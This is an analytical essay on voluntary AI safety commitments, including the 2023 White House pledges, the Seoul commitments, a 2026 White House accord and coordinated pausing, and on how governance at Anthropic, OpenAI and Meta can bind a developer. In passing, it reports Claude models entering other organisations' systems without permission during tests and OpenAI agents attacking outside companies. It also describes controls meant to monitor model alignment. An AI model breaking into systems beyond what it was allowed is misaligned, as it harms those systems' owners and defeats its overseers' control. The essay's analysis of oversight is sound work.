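| Who | 16 named companies | 20 named companies | Six companies, through their leaders' signatures | Unclear |
| Activity | Testing, securing and reporting on generative models | Developing and deploying frontier models | Training and deploying frontier models | Developing and using AI in general |
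| Trigger | A model that beats the industry's best, or the company's own best | Risk thresholds that each company sets for itself | None; the controls run all the time | None announced |
| Required action | Eight commitments, several of them very general | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | Four layers of controls and audits | Use ten principles as a guide |
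| Deadline | None, though companies were to start at once | February 2025 for the framework | None at first; dates added in December | None announced |
| Judge | None | Each company | An outside auditor or evaluator and a committee of the company's own board | None announced |
| Evidence | Public reports on new models | Public information, except where it is too sensitive | Reports to the board committee | None announced |
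| Release | Ends when regulation covers the same issues | Companies may change their approach if they explain why in public | None; a later law may take over | None announced |

The 2023 text shows how much a commitment's coverage can depend on one definition. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose models trailed its rivals' could sign without ever producing a covered model. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. This brought in the weaker developers but still left out any new model slightly less powerful than its maker's best, however many people used it.

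In that text's release clause, the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The US government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments, so they remained in place after the administration that had asked for them left office.

### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to find out whether companies kept their commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. They then searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator if they found enough public evidence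 that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had joined a year after the others, scored 13 percent.

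The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the first group's ordinary business. The individual scores support this. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, lower than the September average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large frontier developer with a safety staff and a habit of publishing. Forum membership may also help, since the Forum issues technical reports on how to carry out such commitments, but these figures don't show whether members scored higher because of the Forum or because of the kind of company that joins it.

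Companies scored highest on marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them, averaging 92 percent. But half of the companies had no models that produce images or sound, and many got the points because the commitment did not apply to them. The eight that had such models averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) The second-lowest average, 34 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

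Some of the points show how a company can satisfy a loose promise. Every company earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably passed on information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

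The study measures what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company may have guarded its weights well and, for security reasons, published nothing about it. The scores can also make companies look better than they deserve. All 16 reported on what their models could do, but they had commercial reasons to do that even without a pledge, and the study cannot show how they would have behaved without signing.

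The scorers' rate of disagreement may be the most useful finding for anyone drafting a commitment. Although they had the same documents and had worked out criteria for each indicator, their first scores differed in 117 of the 480 cases, or about a quarter. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguous wording. A tribunal asked to punish a developer on the same text would face the same difficulty, and the developer's lawyers would argue for the more lenient reading each time.

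To address these problems, they recommend that a commitment name its goal and the evidence that would count as meeting it. It should target particular companies or a particular layer of the industry, since a promise to guard model weights means little from a company that mostly uses other people's models. Companies should also have to publish what they did, perhaps in a report six months after signing.

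### What happened after Seoul

The Seoul commitments went further than the 2023 text in two ways. They gave each company until the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. They also committed each company not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

The deadline made part of the promise easy to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 had signed at Seoul or joined later, so eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline.

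The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds for stopping. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would accept or stated which capabilities would make them pause development, and without a fixed threshold no one can show that a company has crossed it.

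In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public, but it did not publish safety information about the model until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the transparency commitment it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and it had earlier described the March release as experimental. Both sides could continue to believe they were right because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing safety information, does not define a release, and names nobody to settle disputes.

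### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name taken from Trump's order the same day that federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Nvidia makes most of the chips that the other companies use.

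Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed in 2023 and both develop models and rent out computing power on a very large scale. No Chinese developer signed either, though one, Zhipu AI, had signed at Seoul.

Each company undertook to set up four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

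1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
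3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them anyway.

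The third and fourth layers improve on the earlier pledges by giving someone other than the company's managers the job of finding faults. But the company chooses its auditor, the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the report to be shared with the other signatories, the government or the public, so an auditor could find serious failings at one developer without the other five learning of them.

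The first layer is ambiguous about whether a company promises to prevent such incidents or only to have robust controls meant to prevent them. Before the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Another such case would breach the first promise but not necessarily the second, since even robust controls sometimes fail. The second reading fits the grammar of the sentence slightly better, and a developer accused of a breach would certainly prefer it.

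It is also unclear to whom the companies owe these commitments. The document is a "joint" commitment, but its opening states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That sounds more like six separate promises made at the same time than promises the rival companies made to one another. On Gilbert's account of joint commitment, this difference determines whether Google, for example, has standing to object if Meta dismisses its auditor.

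The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A moral obligation can have some force among people who must keep dealing with one another, but the companies have put up no stake that they would forfeit by ignoring this one.

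### The deadlines of December and January

The accord had no dates until December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed a timetable with them. The task force is chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and had adopted its charter in October. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five items from the White House's statement. The right-hand column below applies the drafting test to each item.

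| Date | What each company agreed to do | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No team exists, though an old team with a new name might count |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No contract exists; there is no date for finishing an audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | No announcement appears |
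| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | No standards exist; weak ones may be enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | Hardly at all, since the company need only try |

These dates turn a general promise into something a journalist can ask about on 1 January. They make it much easier to spot a company that does nothing than one that does the minimum. The roadmap is the easiest item to check, because the announcement is itself what the company promised.

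Reports differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which is more accurate as long as no one has announced a penalty.

The timetable also shows why a commitment should cover successors. Musk signed for xAI in September, but the White House's December list named SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI earlier that year. Nobody seems to have disputed that the promise carried over. The case would be harder if a developer sold its most advanced research group to a company that had signed nothing.

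### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 and launched ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises policy conferences, ran the confidential discussions in between. The principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, prudence in developing the most advanced AI, benefits and burdens that are shared fairly, and people to remain accountable. They also call on developers to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design".

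It is unclear who agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, following the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions only contributors, including participants from those companies and from Amazon. Contributing to a text commits a company much less than signing it does, so a company accused of ignoring the principles could reasonably answer that it never promised to follow them.

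The foundation describes the principles as a way to frame values and ask the right questions, and says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed them, saying developers must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". The principles probably attracted so many companies because they required so little, though principles of this sort may influence the contents of a later, stricter agreement.

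### Promises to slow down together

None of the four texts limits how fast the companies may develop AI. Only the Seoul commitments could require a developer to stop, and then only at a threshold the developer chooses. Several proposals would have developers slow down or stop provided that others do the same.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme with five steps:

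1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put safety precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

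The third step distinguishes the scheme from an ordinary safety framework and changes a developer's incentive to be honest. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer $600 million if it stopped alone and lost customers to its rivals, but only $100 million if they all stopped. If the developer has a 40% chance of being caught hiding a failed test, the sanction needed to deter it falls from $1.5 billion when it would pause alone to $250 million when all would pause.

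The burden shifts to the other developers, who have to stop because of a fault in somebody else's model. Each of them could gain by quietly continuing while the rest wait. A lagging company might even welcome a failed test, since it would halt the leaders too. Companies could also dispute the meaning of "related". If one company's model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, a rival could claim that its own work on software agents is unrelated. A workable agreement would have to list in advance which kinds of work stop after which kinds of failure.

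Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the developers to the scheme. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily and only public pressure holds it to its commitment. In the second, the developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests all the participants' models, and the participants agree to pause if any model fails. The fourth makes both the testing and the pausing a legal duty.

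The single auditor settles two of the eight drafting points, because the same body applies the same tests to every developer and sees the evidence directly. It can also tell the other developers that a model has failed without revealing how that model was built. But the agreement would then depend heavily on the auditor and on whoever pays it. Alaga and Schuett think the idea is promising but warn of practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

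In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads a frontier developer, set out a plan for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, which he argued they must do. He had thought such proposals made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

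His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
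3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unconditionally, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies. Anthropic's commitment comes closer than any other part of the plan to passing the drafting test, because it names the party, the action and the starting date, and lets people see whether the company keeps its other promises. However, it is still one company's promise, and Anthropic could withdraw it.

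The second step is the collective commitment itself, whose terms remain open. Amodei explains that pacing means companies take "adequate time" to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm this. It does not mean halting training. One open question is how much time is adequate for a given model. A fixed number of months would be easy to check but might suit one model and not the next. A test score would track the danger more closely, provided that researchers have a test they trust. If the evaluators decide, most of the negotiation will be about who they are and who can replace them.

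The plan shares part of its name with the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. An employee petition can pressure managers, but it doesn't bind any company, because employees have no authority to commit their employers. Amodei has that authority only at Anthropic.

Anthropic also stated in 2026 that it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so. Such statements, like the one Hassabis made in January, are useful signals that a company sees its problem as one of assurance. They fall short as commitments because an expectation is a forecast of one's own behaviour. A company that then failed to slow down could say that it had changed its mind. On Pettit's account, a company that makes a pledge gives up that excuse.

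It would be very difficult to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise in its 2018 charter, even though the wording is firm. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival project that comes close to building human-level AI first. The charter gives an unusually specific example of a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But the rival must also be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI decides whether it is.

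### How a release clause can protect or empty a promise

A developer that keeps its commitment while its rivals break theirs may lose its business and make nobody safer. A release clause limits that loss, as the assurance game shows. The yearly payoffs in that game were 3 each if both developers comply, 1 each if neither does, and 0 for a lone complier and 2 for its rival. If each developer has to choose once for ten years, it should still comply only if it puts its rival's chance of complying above 50 percent. A clause that frees a developer after one year if its rival has not complied lowers that threshold to 5 percent, because a lone complier then gets 0 for only one year and its rival gets 2 for only one year. If it takes five years to confirm a breach, the threshold is 25 percent.

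A good release clause can persuade a wary company to join, as long as someone confirms breaches quickly, but it can also end the agreement over a false alarm. If five members each have a 5 percent chance per year of being falsely suspected of a breach, and any false alarm frees everybody, the agreement has a 77 percent chance of surviving its first year and a 46 percent chance of surviving three. If an evaluator has to confirm each breach and rejects nine in ten of the false alarms, the chance of surviving three years rises to 93 percent.

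Companies have written release clauses into their own frameworks, and these leave the company to confirm that the conditions for release are met. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Public acknowledgement is the most valuable of these conditions because it is the only one outsiders can check.

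The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that this would add little to the existing danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The reasoning is sound for one company, but once one developer has dropped its safeguards, every other developer can use the same reasoning to follow, and each adds less to the danger than the one before.

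Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser than either. Under it, Google's adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google can rely on this clause from the start, because some organisation in the field will always lack similar protocols. The promise therefore binds the company only as far as it chooses.

All three clauses refer to rivals in general, including those that have promised nothing. A single careless developer outside the group, perhaps in another country, could therefore release every member from its commitment. Drafters can limit this risk by naming the companies whose conduct counts and by requiring that the outsider's model be at least as capable as the members' own.

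The agreement can also limit how far one member's breach releases the others. The breach could suspend only the duty that the member broke, for 90 days at a time, while the duties to test, admit evaluators and report incidents continue. The careful developers would then still know what the others were doing, which they would need to know before agreeing to slow down again.

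## Binding one company from the inside

Engineers train the models, so when chief executives sign a joint commitment to stop training, it has no effect until someone with authority over those engineers orders them to stop.

### How a promise reaches the engineers

Suppose a developer has promised its rivals that it will stop training any model that fails a particular cyberattack test, and will neither use nor sell that model. It can put the promise into practice in five steps:

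1. The board of directors adopts the rule by resolution, which also binds the directors who voted against it.
2. The board gives a named officer the authority to stop training and block a release. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made these decisions. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.
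3. Managers write the rule into everyday procedures. The software that allocates computing power might, for example, reject a training job that the officer has not approved.
4. Employment contracts oblige staff to follow lawful instructions. An engineer who starts a forbidden training run can lose their job, and often valuable shares as well.
5. Test results and complaints go back up to people who can act on them. Anthropic, for example, has a written policy on how staff can report breaches of its framework and on protecting them from retaliation.

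The reporting step is easy to neglect. If a bad result must go through three managers and each passes it on nine times in ten, the board hears of only 73 percent of bad results. A testing team that reports directly to a committee of the board avoids this loss. The White House accord calls for such a committee, and Anthropic's board already had one for safety and risk when the company filed to go public in October 2026. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's two members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

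These steps bind everyone below the board, but the board can repeal the rule by the same majority that adopted it. An engineer who objects has no right to insist on the old rule. American courts are unlikely to intervene, because they generally leave business decisions to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces the chain of control at Anthropic from those who elect the board, through the directors who supervise management, to the executives and staff who decide how to train and deploy its model. To bind its own leaders, a company therefore has to give somebody else the power to choose directors, block decisions, prevent changes to the charter or sue.

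### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It holds this power through a special class of stock that carries no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed for its share sale. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

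The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because the trustees would have to judge when a technical dispute was serious enough to justify replacing directors.

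The trust can also lose its majority if a seat goes unfilled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the seven-seat board before the share sale. The trust was entitled to elect four directors, but one had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break most ties.

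Separately from the trust, Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. If no majority of the founders agrees, that share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

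Whether the trust can bind the founders depends on who can abolish it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the lawyers who helped design the trust explain that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and the employees, who hold their own class of voting stock, can together overrule the trust. The need for both groups to agree is a real obstacle, but both are insiders who gain financially when the company grows.

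### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's commercial arm. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the plan if the company accepted conditions. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can demand further safeguards or halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

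As written, these conditions are stronger than Anthropic's trust. The committee can stop a particular model without replacing anybody, and public officials can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so in overruling the board they would largely have been overruling themselves. The chair of the safety committee is an exception, because the conditions bar the chair from the company's board.

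The attorneys general could also agree to loosen the conditions. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do so.

### Benefit corporations and founder control

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

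This duty does more to allow restraint than to require it. Directors who delay a profitable model can cite the public purpose to an angry shareholder, but directors who release it can say that they weighed the same interests and decided differently. A person harmed by the model cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. Only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's share price on 30 November 2026, $2 million would have bought about 20,000 shares.

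Delaware also requires a report to shareholders at least every two years, and Anthropic plans to publish one annually. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings and ends with a commentary from the trust. A Delaware company can normally give up its benefit status with only the approval of its board and a majority of the voting stock. Elon Musk's xAI, then a Nevada company, dropped its benefit status in 2024, and the change received little public attention until the following year.

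Meta has no comparable outside check. Mark Zuckerberg chairs its board, runs the company and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, holds about 60 percent of the votes. Other investors cannot remove him for honouring a safety promise at the expense of growth, or for breaking one.

| Device | Who appoints? | Who can veto? | Who can amend it? | Who can sue? |
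|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees choose their successors and elect most directors | The trust has no direct veto over models; its directors can vote against a release | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | Shareholders with a large enough stake, over the balancing duty |
| OpenAI's foundation | The foundation chooses the company's directors | Its safety committee can halt a release | OpenAI, after notifying the attorneys general; changing the 2025 conditions needs their agreement | The attorneys general, to protect the charitable purpose |
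| Benefit corporation status | The usual electors; the status changes nothing | Nobody gains a veto | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Founder control at Meta | Zuckerberg's votes elect the board | Zuckerberg, in practice | The board, with Zuckerberg's votes | Shareholders, over directors' duties or misleading statements, but not over a safety promise as such |

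None of the four lets a rival developer sue over a broken safety promise. For that, the rival needs a contract.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had the authority to do this because the nonprofit controlled the business. OpenAI had warned investors that its mission came before their profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

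The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too.

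On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had used their legal power properly, but the dismissal lasted only five days because the staff could leave together and a rich investor was ready to employ them.

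The crisis shows that a board needs good information before it confronts management. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The crisis does not show that staff would reject every costly safety decision, because the dispute was about trust in a popular leader and the board never asked employees to delay a particular model. Staff might accept a delay that came with published test results and the chief executive's support.

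Investors and suppliers can apply similar pressure without votes. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock in Anthropic, but they supply computing power it needs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. A trust can protect directors from shareholders who demand faster releases, but the company still has to earn enough to pay bills of that size.

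### Safety frameworks and their revisions

A developer's safety framework contains many of the rules that its managers would enforce under a collective commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks, using the versions in force that December. Nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight, all but those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, gave conditions for halting its development. All 12 provided for some form of accountability and for their own revision.

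The company makes the key judgements even when its commitment is firmly worded. Meta's framework, for example, commits it to stop development if a model reaches a "critical" risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, but Meta decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers still write them.

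Revisions can tighten a framework as well as loosen it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a danger level for harmful manipulation that September. New evidence can justify either kind of change, so a rule against all revision would be unwise. But a company may loosen a rule just as it becomes hard to follow. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, Anthropic amended those rules so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

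Anthropic has revised its policy more often since then. It introduced a third version in February 2026, and further versions took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" and publishes a marked-up copy of each revision. Under the May 2025 version, the board had to approve changes and consult the trust, but did not need the trust's consent.

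### What Anthropic changed about pausing

The first version of the policy, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, regardless of what other developers were doing. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

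Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Tests had also been less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often hard to say whether a model had crossed a threshold. The strongest security measures were probably beyond any single company, and governments had not required them of everyone.

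Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead, which is when the new version releases Anthropic from it. The Next Web said the revision weakened the company's safety pledge. Chris Painter of METR warned that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Defenders answered that published policies also help lawmakers, who can more easily require a safeguard that several companies already use, even if none has promised to keep it forever.

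Anthropic's reasoning fits an assurance game, but the new condition may seldom apply. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Two nearly level companies could each honestly believe the other is ahead, and then neither would have to delay under a clause like Anthropic's.

Anthropic also set dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it can change them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goals that the company has completed or substantially altered. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so, with a deadline of January 2027. It met that goal in October 2026. The public record makes it easier to notice when Anthropic misses or weakens a goal, but the company imposes no penalty on itself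 for doing so.

### The steps of November 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic still seemed unwilling to slow down alone. Mowshowitz took its filing to mean that it would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but would pace its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thought its business plan depended on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

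In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. The announcement came on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. The steps fit a framework that he wants governments to make law, and he described them as voluntary "first steps" that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time".

| Step | Terms | How firmly Anthropic has fixed it |
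|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model to improve its successors | 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" | An experiment; Anthropic may lengthen the wait |
| Delay pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Already under way; longer if safety and security work falls short |
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | In effect | Anthropic decides when to resume |
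| Move more than 100 additional engineers to safety | Planned | Management can reassign them again |

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training mainly to gain time to protect its model weights and improve the next model's alignment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the delay had already helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

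The delay is the most convincing of the four steps because Anthropic has already lost weeks it cannot recover. However, it could still start pretraining in January even if outsiders think its safeguards are not ready.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so how much it slows them depends on how much better the new model is at AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the old model doubles the pace of research and the new one would raise it to 2.5 times the pace without AI, a 14-day wait would lose about three days of progress at the new pace, and a 90-day wait would lose 18. Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Anthropic could also use the time for more tests,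 but two weeks would be too short to catch a problem that takes a month to find.

The wait also leaves some room to interpret whether a model "advances the frontier" and which research counts as improving future models. A promise to a group of rivals would need definitions of both, and someone other than Anthropic to apply them.

Anthropic's stock market listing adds a limited legal restraint. The law punishes a company for deceiving investors about its safety practices, but it does not generally make the company continue them. If Anthropic told investors that it was waiting 14 days and secretly did not, shareholders who lost money could try to sue it for misleading them. They would have a much weaker case if Anthropic announced that it was abandoning the wait.

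Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the deeper problem is that Anthropic's own safety standard is still far too low. The company hopes rivals will copy its good practices, but it also competes with them to build more powerful AI, which encourages them to hurry.

OpenAI published a similar essay a few hours after Amodei's. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Altman and Brockman described a comparable delay to OpenAI's next flagship model. The two delays may have made both companies safer, but neither company promised the other anything.

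### What a group gains from members that are companies

A company that joins a collective agreement can make its own staff comply, so the group does not have to persuade thousands of engineers individually. The group can concentrate on holding the few people who lead each company to their commitments.

A consortium can ask for evidence that the people with authority over each member have given the necessary orders. Each member could supply its board resolution, name the officer who can stop training, and give the others 60 days' notice before changing either. OpenAI has a similar duty to warn the attorneys general, but here the warning would go to rivals, who could prepare a response.

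The group should also check who can reverse a chief executive's signature. At Meta, Zuckerberg can commit the company and has the votes to defend his decision. At Anthropic, directors elected by the trust could overrule Amodei, so a board resolution would be more secure than his signature alone. At OpenAI, the foundation could replace the directors who approved the agreement, which is a reason for the foundation to sign as well.

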